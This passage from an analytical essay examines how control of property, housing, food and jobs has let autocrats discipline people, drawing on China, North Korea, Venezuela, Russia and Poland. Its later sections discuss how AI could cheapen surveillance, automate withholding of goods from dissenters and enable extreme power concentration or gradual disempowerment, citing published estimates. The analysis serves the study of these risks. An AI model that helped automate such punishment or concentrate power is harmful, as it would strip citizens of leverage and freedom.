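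### Owners who prefer the autocrat

Both claims taken from Hayek and Friedman concern people who already oppose the ruler, but many owners don't. In *Contingent Democrats* (2000), Eva Bellin argues that business supports democracy only when democracy serves its interests. In countries that industrialized late, this depends mainly on how much business relies on the state's favour for its profits and how much it fears what poor voters or organized workers would do with power.

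| | Profits depend heavily on the state | Profits depend less on the state |
|---|---|---|
| **Business fears the poor** | Indonesia: opposed democracy | Mexico from the late 1970s: leaned towards it |
| **Business has less to fear** | Saudi Arabia: ambivalent | South Korea and Brazil by the late 1980s: supported it |

In Indonesia, officials handed out licences, contracts and credit as they chose, often to companies they owned themselves. Most large private businesses belonged to the Chinese minority, which had suffered repeated attacks and saw a strong state as protection. Business leaders stayed sceptical of democracy even after President Suharto fell in 1998. In Saudi Arabia, welfare spending had removed much of business owners' fear of the poor, but some manufacturers survived only because the state guaranteed their profits. Their owners petitioned for fairer courts while declaring their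 loyalty to the king.

South Korean business went from supporting the government to opposing it. The state had controlled the banks since 1961 and used them to reward obedient companies. In the 1980s it began to loosen its control of the banks and withdrew many subsidies, while the largest companies found ways to raise money without its help. The founder of Hyundai started his own party, which won 17 per cent of the vote in the 1992 parliamentary election. But business had not led the protests by students and other citizens that forced the government to accept competitive elections in 1987. After Hyundai's founder also ran for president and lost, the new government prosecuted him for using company money in the campaign.

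Mexican business owners turned against the ruling party while they still had good reason to fear the poor. A new group of exporters depended less on protected markets at home, and many owners were furious when the government nationalized the banks in 1982. Some began to finance the opposition party PAN, which won the presidency in 2000. Seizing property can therefore create the opposition it is meant to prevent, if the owners still have an income the government can't stop.

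Bellin chose these countries because their business owners took different positions, so they illustrate the theory better than they test it. The evidence that dependence on the state matters more than fear of workers comes mainly from Mexico and Saudi Arabia, which differ in many other ways. Fear of workers still appears in newer research. *When Economic Elites Support Democratization* (2026), a study of Argentina, argues that owners in an authoritarian coalition benefit when the state represses labour for them.

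Private employment doesn't always make workers independent either. Mexico's largest union confederation, the CTM, received subsidies and privileged access to housing and credit from the government. In return it delivered votes and limited strikes, and it opposed democratic reform even after the government had begun to allow such reform. Bellin explains that the CTM's members were better off than most poor Mexicans and would have had less bargaining power without the state's help.

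### When ownership depends on permission

Whether officials can cut off an owner's income matters more than the size of the owner's fortune. Kenyan businesspeople could borrow from banks that Moi didn't control, Mexican exporters had customers abroad, and Ivanishvili had made his money in another country. Khodorkovsky was far richer than most of them, but he couldn't move his oilfields, and the courts that tried him didn't restrain Putin. Rich owners check a ruler best when they have several lenders and customers and would gain from a change of government. Small businesses seldom finance a national campaign, but thousands of them can employ people whom officials have fired.

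A ruler could remove both checks without nationalizing anything. The ruler could leave every firm with its owner but require a permit, renewed each year, to borrow, buy electricity or rent computing power. Owners would still compete and keep their profits, so output might hardly fall. But an owner who funded the opposition or hired a dismissed activist would lose the permit. A job at a private school would then be no safer for the school director than his old one. Owners would be in much the same position as the German firms that needed Göring's forms to buy steel, and their employees would depend indirectly on the state.

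Until now, enforcing such a rule on every workshop and market stall would have taken an enormous number of inspectors. AI that reads payments, payrolls and messages could make enforcement much cheaper, without setting any production targets. If AI also produces a few giant firms, as Dai predicts, the ruler's task would be easier still, because a handful of owners could be enough to deny an activist work across the country. AI can therefore weaken the political value of private property even if central planning never works.

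Even private ownership in name only would preserve a class of owners that nationalization destroys, and those owners could finance opposition if the state's control weakened. Kenya's businesspeople had lived for years under governments that could punish them through the banks, but they still had their firms, skills and contacts. When the banks became freer, they could finance a challenger within about a decade. Where the state has taken everything, a new class of owners has to acquire property first, and in Russia much of it came from officials. Those owners were rich within a few years, but prosecutors can still use the way they acquired their companies in the 1990s as grounds for seizing them.

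## How does state control of housing, food and jobs discipline people?

A government that can dismiss a school director can silence one activist, but if it also supplies people's flats, food and medical care, it can discipline a whole town with few arrests. In *The decline of communist power* (1994), the sociologist Andrew Walder used this kind of control to explain why communist governments had lasted so long. He pointed out that the shortages, cynicism and corruption that many observers blamed for their collapse had been obvious for decades while the governments stayed in place.

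### What this control requires

For state control of housing, food and jobs to discipline people, they must depend on their superiors for these goods and have no other source. The superiors must know what people do and say. They must also be able to withhold the goods without losing something they value more, such as a skilled worker they can't replace.

Suppose a state job and flat are worth 100 a month to a worker who could scrape together only 20 without them. If she signs a petition, there is a 25 per cent chance that officials find out, and then a 40 per cent chance that they take away her job and flat. Her expected loss is

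*d* × *w* × (*B* − *A*) = 0.25 × 0.4 × (100 − 20) = 8,

where *d* is the chance that officials find out, *w* the chance that they then withhold the goods, *B* the value of what the state supplies and *A* the value of her best alternative. She signs only if signing is worth more than 8 to her. The table varies these invented numbers.

| | *d* | *w* | *B* − *A* | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
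| Starting point | 25% | 40% | 80 | 8 |
| Better surveillance | 90% | 40% | 80 | 29 |
| Her boss can't spare her | 25% | 5% | 80 | 1 |
| She could earn 80 privately | 25% | 40% | 20 | 2 |
| Better surveillance, and she could earn 80 privately | 90% | 40% | 20 | 7 |

Because the terms multiply, control fails if any of them is close to zero. A good private alternative can also cancel out a large improvement in surveillance.

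### The Chinese work unit

In 1978 nearly four in five urban Chinese workers had a state job. Their factory, school or hospital was their "work unit", which Won's *What Comes Next After Socialism in China* describes as a small welfare state. It allotted flats, paid for medical care and handed out ration coupons. It also decided on promotions, and workers needed its permission to change jobs. Flats were highly prized because city dwellers had an average of only 3.6 square metres of living space each.

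*Communist Neo-Traditionalism* (Walder, 1988) draws on official Chinese sources and interviews in Hong Kong with people who had worked in mainland factories. Supervisors judged workers partly on their political attitude, and the party kept a file on each worker. In every workshop, the party cultivated a loyal minority who supported its campaigns and had a better chance of promotion and a good flat. Other workers resented these activists, which made it harder for the workforce to act together. Workers who felt no loyalty still needed favours, so they stayed on good terms with the officials who could grant them.

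People who have left a country may remember it more harshly than those who stayed, and interviews can't show how often officials withheld a flat for political reasons. Control also varied between workplaces. Walder (1992) surveyed the city of Tianjin and found that some work units could provide much better housing and benefits than others. Employees of a poor unit had less to lose by offending it.

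The threat of losing housing, food or a job also depends on superiors who will carry it out. In May 1989 many Beijing work units let their employees join the protests in Tiananmen Square, and some lent them trucks. The government had to send in the army to end the protests.

Walder argues that markets had weakened this control by letting workers earn money elsewhere and giving officials less reason to punish them. A manager whose career depended on profit did not want to spend working hours on political meetings or promote loyal workers over able ones. Local officials also began to earn money from the private businesses they were supposed to watch. Yet the Chinese party is still in power more than thirty years after Walder wrote, so a regime can survive the loss of much of this control if its economy is growing and it has a strong police force.

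### North Korea's rations

North Korea banned private trade in grain in the late 1950s and fed most of its people through a Public Distribution System. Farmers received a share of their cooperative's harvest, and almost everyone else collected rations, usually twice a month. Ordinary workers were allotted 700 grams of grain a day and heavy labourers 900. People got their ration coupons through their workplace and could lose part of the ration if they missed work. They also needed a permit to travel. The state ranked families by political background, and the ranking influenced who could live in Pyongyang, where supplies were better.

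This let the state punish people without arresting them, but only as long as it kept delivering the food. Rations stopped in parts of the north-east around 1994, as the famine approached, and within a few years most people who had relied on them got little or nothing. People sold their belongings, farmed hillsides, crossed into China or turned to the illegal markets. Women did much of the trading in these markets, because men still had to report to factories that often had no electricity. Many men paid their managers each month to mark them present while they earned money elsewhere.

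In the formula, the value of the ration (*B*) had collapsed, the markets had raised *A*, and managers who took bribes had lowered *w*. In October 2005 the government banned private grain sales and announced that full rations would return, but it didn't have enough grain to provide them. By then the government had survived a decade without reliable rationing, partly because it still had prison camps and an army that it fed first.

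### Food boxes in Venezuela

Venezuela's government did not own every shop, but by 2016 many shops had little to sell and wages bought almost nothing. That year President Nicolás Maduro's government set up neighbourhood committees (CLAPs) to distribute boxes of subsidized rice, pasta and cooking oil. The committees had a political role from early on. Prado (2026) reports in *Delcy pidió en Roma lo que el chavismo negó con los CLAP* that a vice-president called them "political cadres" and that local distribution plans referred to recipients as "voters".

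From 2017, Venezuelans could register for an electronic "Fatherland Card", which officials used to allot food and other benefits. At the regional elections that October, the ruling party set up booths beside polling stations where people could renew the card. *Food, Technology, and Authoritarianism in Venezuela's Elections* (Penfold, 2018) cites accounts of voters who had to leave their card at the booth until they had voted. In the afternoon, organizers could see who hadn't come and contact them. The booths recorded whether people voted, which is much easier to check than how they voted, but some voters doubted that their ballot was secret. The Wall Street Journal's *Venezuela's Maduro, Clinging to Power, Uses Hunger as an Election Weapon* (2018) describes a teacher who despised the government but voted for it because she feared losing her state job and the food that kept her family alive.

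It is harder to say how many people felt the same. Penfold reports that more than 63 per cent of Venezuelans said they depended on the card for important subsidies, but they may not have thought the subsidies depended on their vote. He also cites a telephone survey of 1,200 people by experts working for the opposition. It found that 63 per cent of people registered for food boxes had voted, and 60 per cent of those voters had chosen the government. Official results put national turnout at 61 per cent and the government's share at 54 per cent, so the recipients didn't vote very differently from everyone else. The Curaçao Chronicle's *Delcy Rodríguez Condemns Political Pressure Through Food* reports that Human Rights Watch collected credible complaints that officials had excluded critics from the programme but couldn't establish how common this was.

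Even if people who receive food support the government much more than others do, the government may not be favouring its supporters. Suppose it offers food to 100 people in return for a promise to vote for it. All 50 of its supporters accept, since they would vote for it anyway, but only 20 of the 50 opponents do. Supporters then make up 71 per cent of recipients, although everyone got the same offer. The economist Francisco Rodríguez (2024) makes this point in *How Clientelism Works* and avoids the problem by studying an unexpected election. After the regional elections of November 2021, the state of Barinas had to vote again for governor in January 2022, while neighbouring Apure did not. Rodríguez compared how food distribution changed in the two states. The repeat election made people in Barinas more likely to receive food, and the increase was largest among moderate opposition and third-party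 voters. This is good evidence that the government used food to win votes and targeted people it might persuade.

The opposition won Barinas anyway. In the presidential election of July 2024, the authorities declared Maduro the winner but never published results by polling station. The Carter Center (2025), which had sent observers, said the vote could not be considered democratic. The opposition published its own figures, which gave its candidate 66 per cent, according to Catalyst McGill's *El Carnet de la Patria*. About 82 per cent of households received food boxes in 2025, and slightly more did in 2024. On these figures, and assuming equal turnout among households with and without boxes, nearly three in five voters from households with boxes must have chosen the opposition, even if every other voter did too. Dependence on the boxes didn't stop them from voting against the government in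 secret. When people protested about the result, the government arrested about 2,000 of them.

American forces captured Maduro in January 2026, but the programme continues. In October his successor, acting president Delcy Rodríguez, told a United Nations food forum that food should never be a tool of political pressure. La Verdad's *Delcy Rodríguez activa plan "Venezuela Alimenta" para alcanzar el hambre cero* (2026) reports that she also ordered officials to expand the programme to four million families. About twice as many households said they received boxes in 2025, so either the programme has shrunk or recipients were defined differently in the two counts.

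### Russian employers

Before Russia's parliamentary election of December 2011, someone secretly filmed the mayor of Novokuznetsk, a Siberian industrial city, telling the heads of its largest firms what to say to their workers about the ruling party. He wanted the election to go properly "so it won't be painful or uncomfortable". In *Political Machines at Work*, the political scientists Frye, Reuter and Szakonyi surveyed 922 firms and 1,600 citizens to measure how common such pressure was.

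Twenty-four per cent of the firms said they had allowed some kind of political campaigning at work, and 25 per cent of the employees said their employer had tried to influence whether they voted. The figure for employees was 37 per cent in the federal government and 30 per cent in state enterprises, but still 22 per cent in private firms. Only 11 per cent of employees said their employer had tried to influence which party they chose.

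People may not admit to an interviewer that they voted to keep their job, so Frye and colleagues used a list experiment. They asked one group how many of three harmless things, such as their performance at work, would affect their job, pay or benefits in the coming year. They gave another group the same list with a fourth item, their decision to vote. Nobody had to say which items they had counted. The first group's average was 1.76 and the second's was 1.91, which implies that about 15 per cent of people counted their decision to vote. The sample was small, so the true figure could be anywhere from a few per cent to more than a quarter.

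Russian firms were more likely to mobilize their workers to vote if they belonged to the state, sold to it or had plants they couldn't move. Firms that gave workers benefits such as housing, childcare or a clinic were also more likely to do this. The government could put pressure on the owners, who could then pressure their workers. After the presidential election of March 2012, a third of Russian workers thought their employer might be able to find out how they had voted.

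Employers also seem to be better than party activists at getting people to vote. In *Vote Brokers, Clientelist Appeals, and Voter Turnout* (2019), Frye and colleagues presented people in Russia and Venezuela with imaginary appeals to vote. People responded more strongly to appeals from employers than to those from party activists. But Reuter and Szakonyi concluded from surveys in eight countries that pressure at work can raise turnout while reducing support for the government among the wider public, who think such pressure is improper.

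### Why dictators hand things out

*The Logic of Authoritarian Bargains* (Olofsgård, Desai and Yousef, 2009) describes one explanation for generous dictatorships, which is that citizens give up political influence in return for economic security. This suggests that rulers give most when citizens are strong enough to demand it.

In *Coercive Distribution*, Albertus, Fenner and Slater (2018) argue that rulers often strengthen their own position by handing out goods before anyone forces them to. Distribution can weaken rival elites, whose land or firms the ruler takes, and then make the recipients dependent on the state. Mexico's land reform did both. After the revolution, governments broke up large estates and gave much of the land to peasant communities, whose members could farm it but couldn't legally sell or mortgage it. Private banks would not lend against such land, so farmers relied on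 the state for credit, and the landlords lost the peasants who had depended on them.

A handout can be both a concession and a means of control. Mexico's land reform was partly a concession to peasants who had fought for land, but its conditions also made them dependent on the state. A ruler who only wanted to win their gratitude could have given them full ownership, so the conditions attached to a handout are better evidence of a ruler's purpose than its size.

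### One supplier to blame for everything

Dependence also gives people reasons to cheat. Soviet managers were short of labour, so employees could idle or drink without much fear of dismissal. Many stole materials to sell or use in private jobs. In Hungary, Walder notes, unofficial work of this kind provided a large share of people's income. This work weakened official control by giving people another source of goods, but it also let the police find a crime to charge almost anyone with. In *What Was Socialism, and What Comes Next*, the anthropologist Katherine Verdery says the best starting point for explaining why party rule crumbled is how socialist production was organized and how that affected consumption and markets.

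A state that owns the whole economy also gets blamed for its failures. In a market economy, a worker whose pay falls while meat prices rise may blame an employer, a shop or a bad harvest. In the Soviet city of Novocherkassk, the state set both pay and prices. The locomotive works had recently cut its piece rates when, on 1 June 1962, the government announced an increase in meat prices and a 25 per cent increase for butter. When workers complained that they couldn't afford meat, the plant's director reportedly told them to eat liver pies.

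They went on strike and blocked the railway. The next day thousands marched to the party's offices, where soldiers opened fire. The authorities killed 26 people, and courts later sentenced seven others to death. The government kept the massacre out of the press for more than 25 years. It became much more cautious about prices and left the state price of meat unchanged until 1991. As costs rose, the government had to spend more on subsidies, and the low price lengthened the queues.

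Polish leaders repeatedly had to choose between raising food prices and avoiding unrest. They raised prices in December 1970, and their forces killed more than 40 people in the protests that followed. The party leader lost his job, and the government cancelled the increase two months later. In June 1976 the government raised prices again but withdrew the increase after one day. The authorities dismissed many of the strikers, but a group of intellectuals collected money for their families, which made dismissal less frightening.

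On 1 July 1980 the Polish government raised meat prices by moving better cuts into more expensive shops. Strikes spread, and at first the government ended them one factory at a time by raising wages. In August workers at the Lenin Shipyard in Gdańsk went on strike after managers dismissed Anna Walentynowicz, a crane operator and activist who was five months from retirement. The strikers' 21 demands included an independent trade union, better meat supplies and shorter waits for flats. They also wanted the state to choose managers for ability instead of party membership, which would have taken away one of the state's main rewards for loyalty. The government signed an agreement on 31 August, and the workers formed the union Solidarity. In December 1981 the government imposed martial law. It soon raised food prices steeply while soldiers patrolled the streets, and it also banned Solidarity.

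Shortages don't always lead to revolt. Stalin's government kept control through the famine of 1932–33, and North Korea's did so through the famine of the 1990s. The Polish protesters all had the same complaint on the same day because of a price rise. They also worked together in large factories, had won concessions before and faced a government that hesitated to shoot them again.

### What AI could change

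Governments already use digital systems that make people easier to watch. In Venezuela, the platform behind the Fatherland Card requires users to update their details and answer surveys. According to a 2026 report by the EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency, it collects data on their relatives, neighbours and bank transactions, which officials can use to map social ties, even to people who never registered. The platform's website is registered to the ruling party. Since August 2024 Venezuelans have also been able to report protesters through VenApp, an app originally meant for complaints about broken water pipes and late trains. Much of this is ordinary record-keeping and doesn't need advanced AI.

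In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) examined six AI systems used in countries from the United States to China. They found that governments had combined administrative records and used them for policing and political punishment. They conclude that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of surveillance. Most of the six systems identify people for the police or the army, so the study is good evidence that *d* is rising but offers little evidence on whether AI is deciding who gets food or a flat.

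Automatic withholding on a national scale is still a projection, but it would matter because officials have often failed to enforce penalties. North Korean managers took money to mark absent men as present, and managers in Beijing lent trucks to protesters. Software that cut off a ration or a work permit as soon as it detected dissent could not be bribed or swayed by sympathy, so *w* could rise along with *d*. If AI could also do a skilled employee's work, her manager would have one less reason to protect her.

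AI that made planning work might also prevent the kind of shortages that brought workers onto the streets in Novocherkassk and Gdańsk. Nobody has tested this, and abundance could weaken the state's control in one respect. Walder observed that once most families had a modern flat, the offer of a new one became a much weaker reward. But the state could still threaten to take the flat away. Singapore in the 1990s had no housing shortage like China's, and more than four in five of its people lived in flats the state had built. Before the election of January 1997, Prime Minister Goh Chok Tong warned that districts that chose the opposition would be last to have their housing renovated. His party's share of the vote rose from 61 to 65 per cent, though the threat may not have been the reason.

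Abundance would free people from this control only if they could get goods from someone other than the state. If AI made food very cheap but the ruler banned private sellers, *A* would stay low and the threat would remain.

Individual targeting could also make protest harder to start. A government that now raises the price of meat for everyone could use AI to set a different price or ration for each household, and take most from people who seemed least likely to resist. No government is known to do this with food. Neighbours would still compare what they received, and if the software cut off the wrong family, they would know the government was responsible.

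## Would citizens keep any leverage, and would such regimes last longer?

Knowing whom to blame helps people only if they can deny the government something it needs. Polish strikers could do that in August 1980, because the country's ports and factories stopped without them. AI could weaken people's position by making central planning work, so that a ruler could abolish private business without losing output. It could also make human labour unnecessary, so that strikes would no longer stop production. In Dai's argument the same loyal AI workforce does both, but either change could happen without the other.

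### What people could still withhold

The table shows what citizens could refuse a ruler in each of the four combinations.

| | The economy still needs human labour | AI does nearly all the work |
|---|---|---|
| **Planning still loses output** | Work, taxes, military service and private money for an opposition | Private money, but only from people who own AI firms, land or other capital |
| **Planning works** | Work and military service, but no private money | Obedience and little else |

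If planning works but people still do the jobs, the economy resembles the Soviet Union's without the shortages. No private owner can finance an opposition or hire a dismissed activist, so individuals have little leverage. A large group may have more than before, because the ruler loses more when it strikes. Suppose an economy produces 100 a month and a general strike cuts that by 40. A ruler who takes 30 per cent of output loses 12 a month and should be willing to concede almost that much to end the strike. If a working plan has raised the ruler's share to 50 per cent, the same strike reduces the ruler's income by 20 a month.

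If markets still outperform planning but AI does nearly all the work, a general strike cuts output by only 2 a month. A ruler with a 30 per cent share loses 0.6 a month and can wait out the strike. The people who own the AI companies, the land and the power stations have the leverage. They can move money abroad or pay for a challenger, as long as officials can't cut off their credit or electricity. Everyone else's position depends on how widely ownership is spread and on who votes the shares.

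If planning works and labour is dispensable, a ruler can own the machines and needs only the people who build and maintain them. Citizens can still disobey, block roads or damage data centres, and in a democracy they can vote. But disobedience stops working once the ruler can easily overcome it, and votes count only if someone with enough force will uphold the result.

### Why governments have needed their people

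Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) think people could lose their influence without a coup or a rebellious AI. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, they distinguish the deliberate ways people steer a government, such as voting, from the unplanned influence people have because the government can't function without them. They think this unplanned influence may matter more than elections do, and that people overlook it because they have had it in every state so far.

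Governments depend on people for taxes, security and the law. Most tax revenue comes from people's work, so governments gain from having an educated population. Soldiers and police come from that population and may refuse to fire on it, and judges can soften the law. Davidson and colleagues feared that a ruler would replace such people with AI to seize power, but citizens could also lose their leverage without anyone intending it. Governments would have strong reasons to replace these people anyway, since rival states may be doing the same, and AI officials would be cheaper and would not build up followings of their own as human officials do.

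Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise at first, then collapse before AI has taken over the last tasks. Workers' leverage could follow the same path, because a few thousand people who run the power grid could stop an otherwise automated economy. A ruler would have good reason to pay those people well and keep them apart from everyone else.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would fix the economic problem by making people depend more on the state, which would gain leverage over them as they lose their leverage over it. The North Korean ration and the Venezuelan food box show how officials can use that kind of dependence. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar describes a less brutal version in which elections continue, the candidate who offers voters the most money wins, and people go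 along with it because they are getting rich. Meanwhile, a handful of people decide foreign policy and investment and shape what the public believes.

Proponents of a related argument warn of an "intelligence curse", modelled on the "resource curse" that is supposed to afflict countries rich in oil or minerals. Governments build schools and companies train staff because they expect a return in taxes and profits. If AI earns the money, that return disappears. Parents may well still want human teachers, as critics often reply, but proponents answer that the government will no longer gain by paying for them. They add that a state which taxed AI heavily to support its people could fall behind states that didn't. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on company profits supplied only 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, so most rich democracies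 are still far from depending on AI for their revenue.

History supports part of this. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that countries which raised mass armies for the world wars taxed the rich much more heavily than countries which didn't, partly because conscripts' families demanded that the wealthy sacrifice something too. Schools are a less convincing example. Agustina Paglayan, whose work Kulveit and colleagues cite, argues that governments often expanded primary schooling after civil conflict to teach children obedience. Those governments attended to their people out of fear rather than a need for their skills. AI workers would end the need for people's skills, but rulers would still have reason to fear their people unless they also had AI police or soldiers.

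Retired people are a counterexample to the simplest form of the argument. They do little paid work and no military service, yet rich democracies spend more on pensions than on almost anything else, because retirees vote and younger voters expect to grow old. So elections can protect people whom the economy doesn't need, as long as courts and armies still enforce the results. The argument is therefore much stronger for existing autocracies than for established democracies. Economist Jean-Paul Carvalho's *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) treats the breakdown of democratic institutions under AGI as a tail risk, meaning unlikely but very harmful.

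Some critics doubt that AI will replace people so completely. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi deny that AGI can be expected to produce a bureaucracy without humans. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment all assume uninterrupted technical progress. That assumption has held up well so far. But a government could keep human officials long after it stopped needing most human workers, and those officials could still refuse orders.

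### Do oil states neglect their people?

Oil states offer a test of whether a government serves its people less when it has income other than taxes. The political scientist Michael Ross found that, among 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even allowing for income and other differences. He suggested that oil governments can keep taxes low and hand out benefits, so people demand less of them, and can also afford more police and soldiers. In *The Oil Curse* (2012) he reported that oil states were 50 per cent more likely than other countries to be autocracies.

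Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reached the opposite conclusion in 2011. Ross had mostly compared oil countries with other countries, which can mislead because a country that was already an autocracy when it struck oil still appears as evidence that oil supports autocracy. Haber and Menaldo used records that in some cases go back to 1800 and asked whether each country became less democratic as its income from oil and minerals grew. They found no sign that it did, and in some tests higher resource income was associated with slightly more democracy.

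The two results differ partly because they cover different periods. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries, so governments had less of it to spend on staying in power. Nationalizations and a steep rise in prices then increased governments' oil income. In 2014, Jørgen Andersen and Ross reran Haber and Menaldo's analysis, allowing the effect of oil to change over time. They found that oil hindered democracy after about 1980 but not before, a change that doesn't show up in an average over two centuries. Menaldo has since argued that weak governments search harder for oil because they can't collect other taxes, in which case weak institutions would explain both the oil and the autocracy.

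Andersen and Ross's explanation seems better for the period since 1980, because it fits Mahdavi's finding that governments that nationalized oil lasted longer. If it is right, income from AI would weaken citizens mainly when it goes to the state. A ruler who nationalized the AI companies would be in a similar position to an oil government after the 1970s. If private owners kept most of the profits, the ruler would still have to bargain with them.

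Oil states also differ widely in how they treat their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received a little over $8,000 per head a year from oil and other resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor. Equatorial Guinea had less time to improve because its oil boom began only in the 1990s, but its ruler's family and friends also took most of the money. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that oil-rich rulers pay for welfare when they fear a mass revolt. Oman's sultan came to power in 1970, during a left-wing rebellion in the province of Dhofar.

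That explanation gives citizens some hope, because they can still win concessions by threatening to rebel, even if a ruler doesn't need their work. But AI might remove that threat too, if it could detect a rebellion early and supply drones to crush it. Oil never gave rulers that ability, because they still needed people to fight for them.

Foreigners make up nearly nine tenths of Qatar's population and do almost all the private-sector work, but they have very little political influence because the state can deport them and recruit others. Qatari citizens do much less of the work and receive generous benefits. So workers who are needed as a group may still have little leverage if the ruler can easily replace each of them. People can also do well without being needed for their work if the ruler wants their loyalty.

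### Which autocracies last?

Autocracies might last longer if citizens had less leverage, though citizens are only one of the threats they face. The commentator Christopher Armitage points out in *Regime Fragility in the United States* (2026) that research on whether a constitutional order survives is separate from research on whether the coalition in power does. The political scientists Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz study the ruling group and its rules for choosing leaders. By their definition, a regime survives a change of party secretary but ends when rebels or voters replace the party. Their data cover 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, a period in which about half of regime changes replaced one autocracy with another.

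In an earlier version of the data, published in 1999, Geddes found that military regimes lasted about 9 years on average, personal dictatorships 15 and single-party regimes 23, excluding parties that foreign troops kept in power. She explained the differences by what members of the ruling group stand to lose. Officers can return to barracks with their careers intact, and many prefer that to a split in the army. Factions in a ruling party all do better in office than out of it, so they have reason to settle their quarrels. A personal dictator's followers may lose everything when he falls, so they defend him, but few regimes built around one man survive long without him.

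Economic crises have threatened military regimes most. Single-party regimes have often survived long and severe ones, because party branches can direct scarce goods to anyone who might cause trouble and leave others without. These patterns are averages, and rulers who could build a strong party may have been more secure to begin with. Still, they suggest that preventing crises through planning would prolong a communist regime less than its poor economic record implies. Suppose economic crises caused a quarter of the breakdowns of single-party regimes. If AI prevented all those crises and changed nothing else, the average life of these regimes would rise from 23 years to about 31.

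AI that replaced people could even shorten a regime's life. A ruler who no longer needed party officials might get rid of the party, as Stalin nearly did in the late 1930s. He would be safer from plots, but he would lose the organization that chooses a successor and persuades the losers to accept the choice. Oil seems to have protected regimes mainly from rival elites. Wright, Frantz and Geddes found in 2015 that rising oil income made autocracies less likely to fall to another autocratic group, probably because it paid for larger armies, but they did not find that it made democratization less likely.

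### Why communist governments lasted, then fell together

Between June and December 1989, communist leaders lost power or began to give it up in six East European countries, most of which they had ruled for over forty years. The Soviet Union followed in 1991. Poor output alone can't explain this timing, because output had been poor before.

Most East European governments had survived earlier revolts with Soviet help. Soviet troops put down uprisings in East Germany in 1953 and Hungary in 1956, and led the invasion that ended Czechoslovakia's reforms in 1968. Gorbachev made clear he would not send them again. When Poland's communists lost an election in June 1989 and the Soviet Union did not intervene, people in neighbouring countries learned that it might not protect their governments either.

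The economist Timur Kuran explained the speed of the collapse by supposing that each person joins a protest once enough others have. Imagine ten people who will join when at least 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 per cent of the group are already protesting. The first person protests alone, because 10 per cent is too few to bring in anyone else. If one of the two people who were waiting for 20 per cent now needs only 10, that person joins, which brings in the next, and soon nine of the ten are protesting. A government can therefore look secure one month and fall the next, although hardly anyone's opinion of it has changed.

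Better output would have removed several of the pressures. In October 1989 East Germany's chief planner, Gerhard Schürer, warned the Politburo that just keeping its foreign debt from growing would mean cutting living standards by 25 to 30 per cent, which would make the country ungovernable. A richer East Germany would have had less debt and fewer people trying to leave. Poles would have had fewer price rises to protest against, and Gorbachev would have had a weaker case for reform.

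Planning that worked would probably have postponed the revolutions of 1989, chiefly by giving Gorbachev less reason to take risks. But it would not have made Lithuanians want to stay in the Soviet Union. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were among the richest Soviet republics, and they led the movement for independence. Romania had repaid nearly all its foreign debt by 1989, at a terrible cost to its people, and its government fell anyway. The protests in Beijing that spring came after ten years of fast growth, although prices had also been rising sharply. China's party survived because its leaders ordered the army to fire and the army obeyed.

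East Germany fell despite having plenty of information about its people. The economist Lionel Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, notes that by the end its secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants, or roughly one for every 60 inhabitants. On 9 October 1989 at least 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, and the security forces let them pass. Cheaper AI surveillance might identify the person whose example would lead others to protest. Martin Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that it helped them prevent later protests. But in Leipzig the government lacked officials willing to start shooting, and cameras would not have changed that.

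### Could a regime last for centuries?

*Extreme power concentration*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that AI could produce states more stable and more totalitarian than any before. Caplan's 2008 chapter "The Totalitarian Threat" had considered how this might happen. He argued that totalitarian systems have had two great weaknesses: new leaders may not believe in the system, as happened after Stalin and Mao died, and richer, freer countries show both leaders and subjects what they are missing.

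The death of a dictator rarely brings down his regime at once. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that the regime survived in 92 per cent of the 79 cases in which a dictator died in office between 1946 and 2014. This fits Caplan's argument, because Khrushchev and Deng kept their parties in power while dismantling much of their predecessors' work. Caplan feared that technology would stop succession from bringing such change. Longer lives would postpone succession, and brain scans or genetic tests might let a leader choose only loyal successors. A world government would remove foreign examples of other systems.

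He gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand. He lowered this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and raised it to 25 per cent if only one country remains. These are guesses, but the gap between them shows how much he thought depended on people being able to see life in other countries. A regime would need a yearly risk of collapse of about 0.07 per cent to have even odds of lasting a thousand years. A regime with an expected life of 23 years has a yearly risk of about 4 per cent, roughly sixty times higher.

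AI fits Caplan's argument better than the technologies he discussed. A ruler could try to give an AI lasting instructions and have it choose or supervise every successor, so that power never passed to someone like Gorbachev. Planning that matched market output would also make foreign countries' consumer goods less enticing, but it would not make those countries look less free or protect the regime from a rival with a stronger army. Goldstein and Salib doubt that any one institution could gain enough dominance to make its values permanent.

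*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) gives a more recent estimate, a chance of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. It was published in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization that studies how advanced AI could change society. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives this century, and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. If the chance of both were only 50 per cent, the estimate from these scenarios would fall to about 12 per cent. The 23 per cent figure combines intuition with a simple model whose inputs are also intuitive guesses, and it comes with wide ranges.

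Most of the estimated risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and an elected leader who allies with a leading AI company. Company leaders acting without a head of government account for only about 8 percentage points, because their own government can see them gaining power and has the means to stop them. This agrees with Linch's reply to Cotra. However, the estimate is about who controls the future, and a group of 25 could have that control and still leave most production to markets.

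### What could strengthen citizens?

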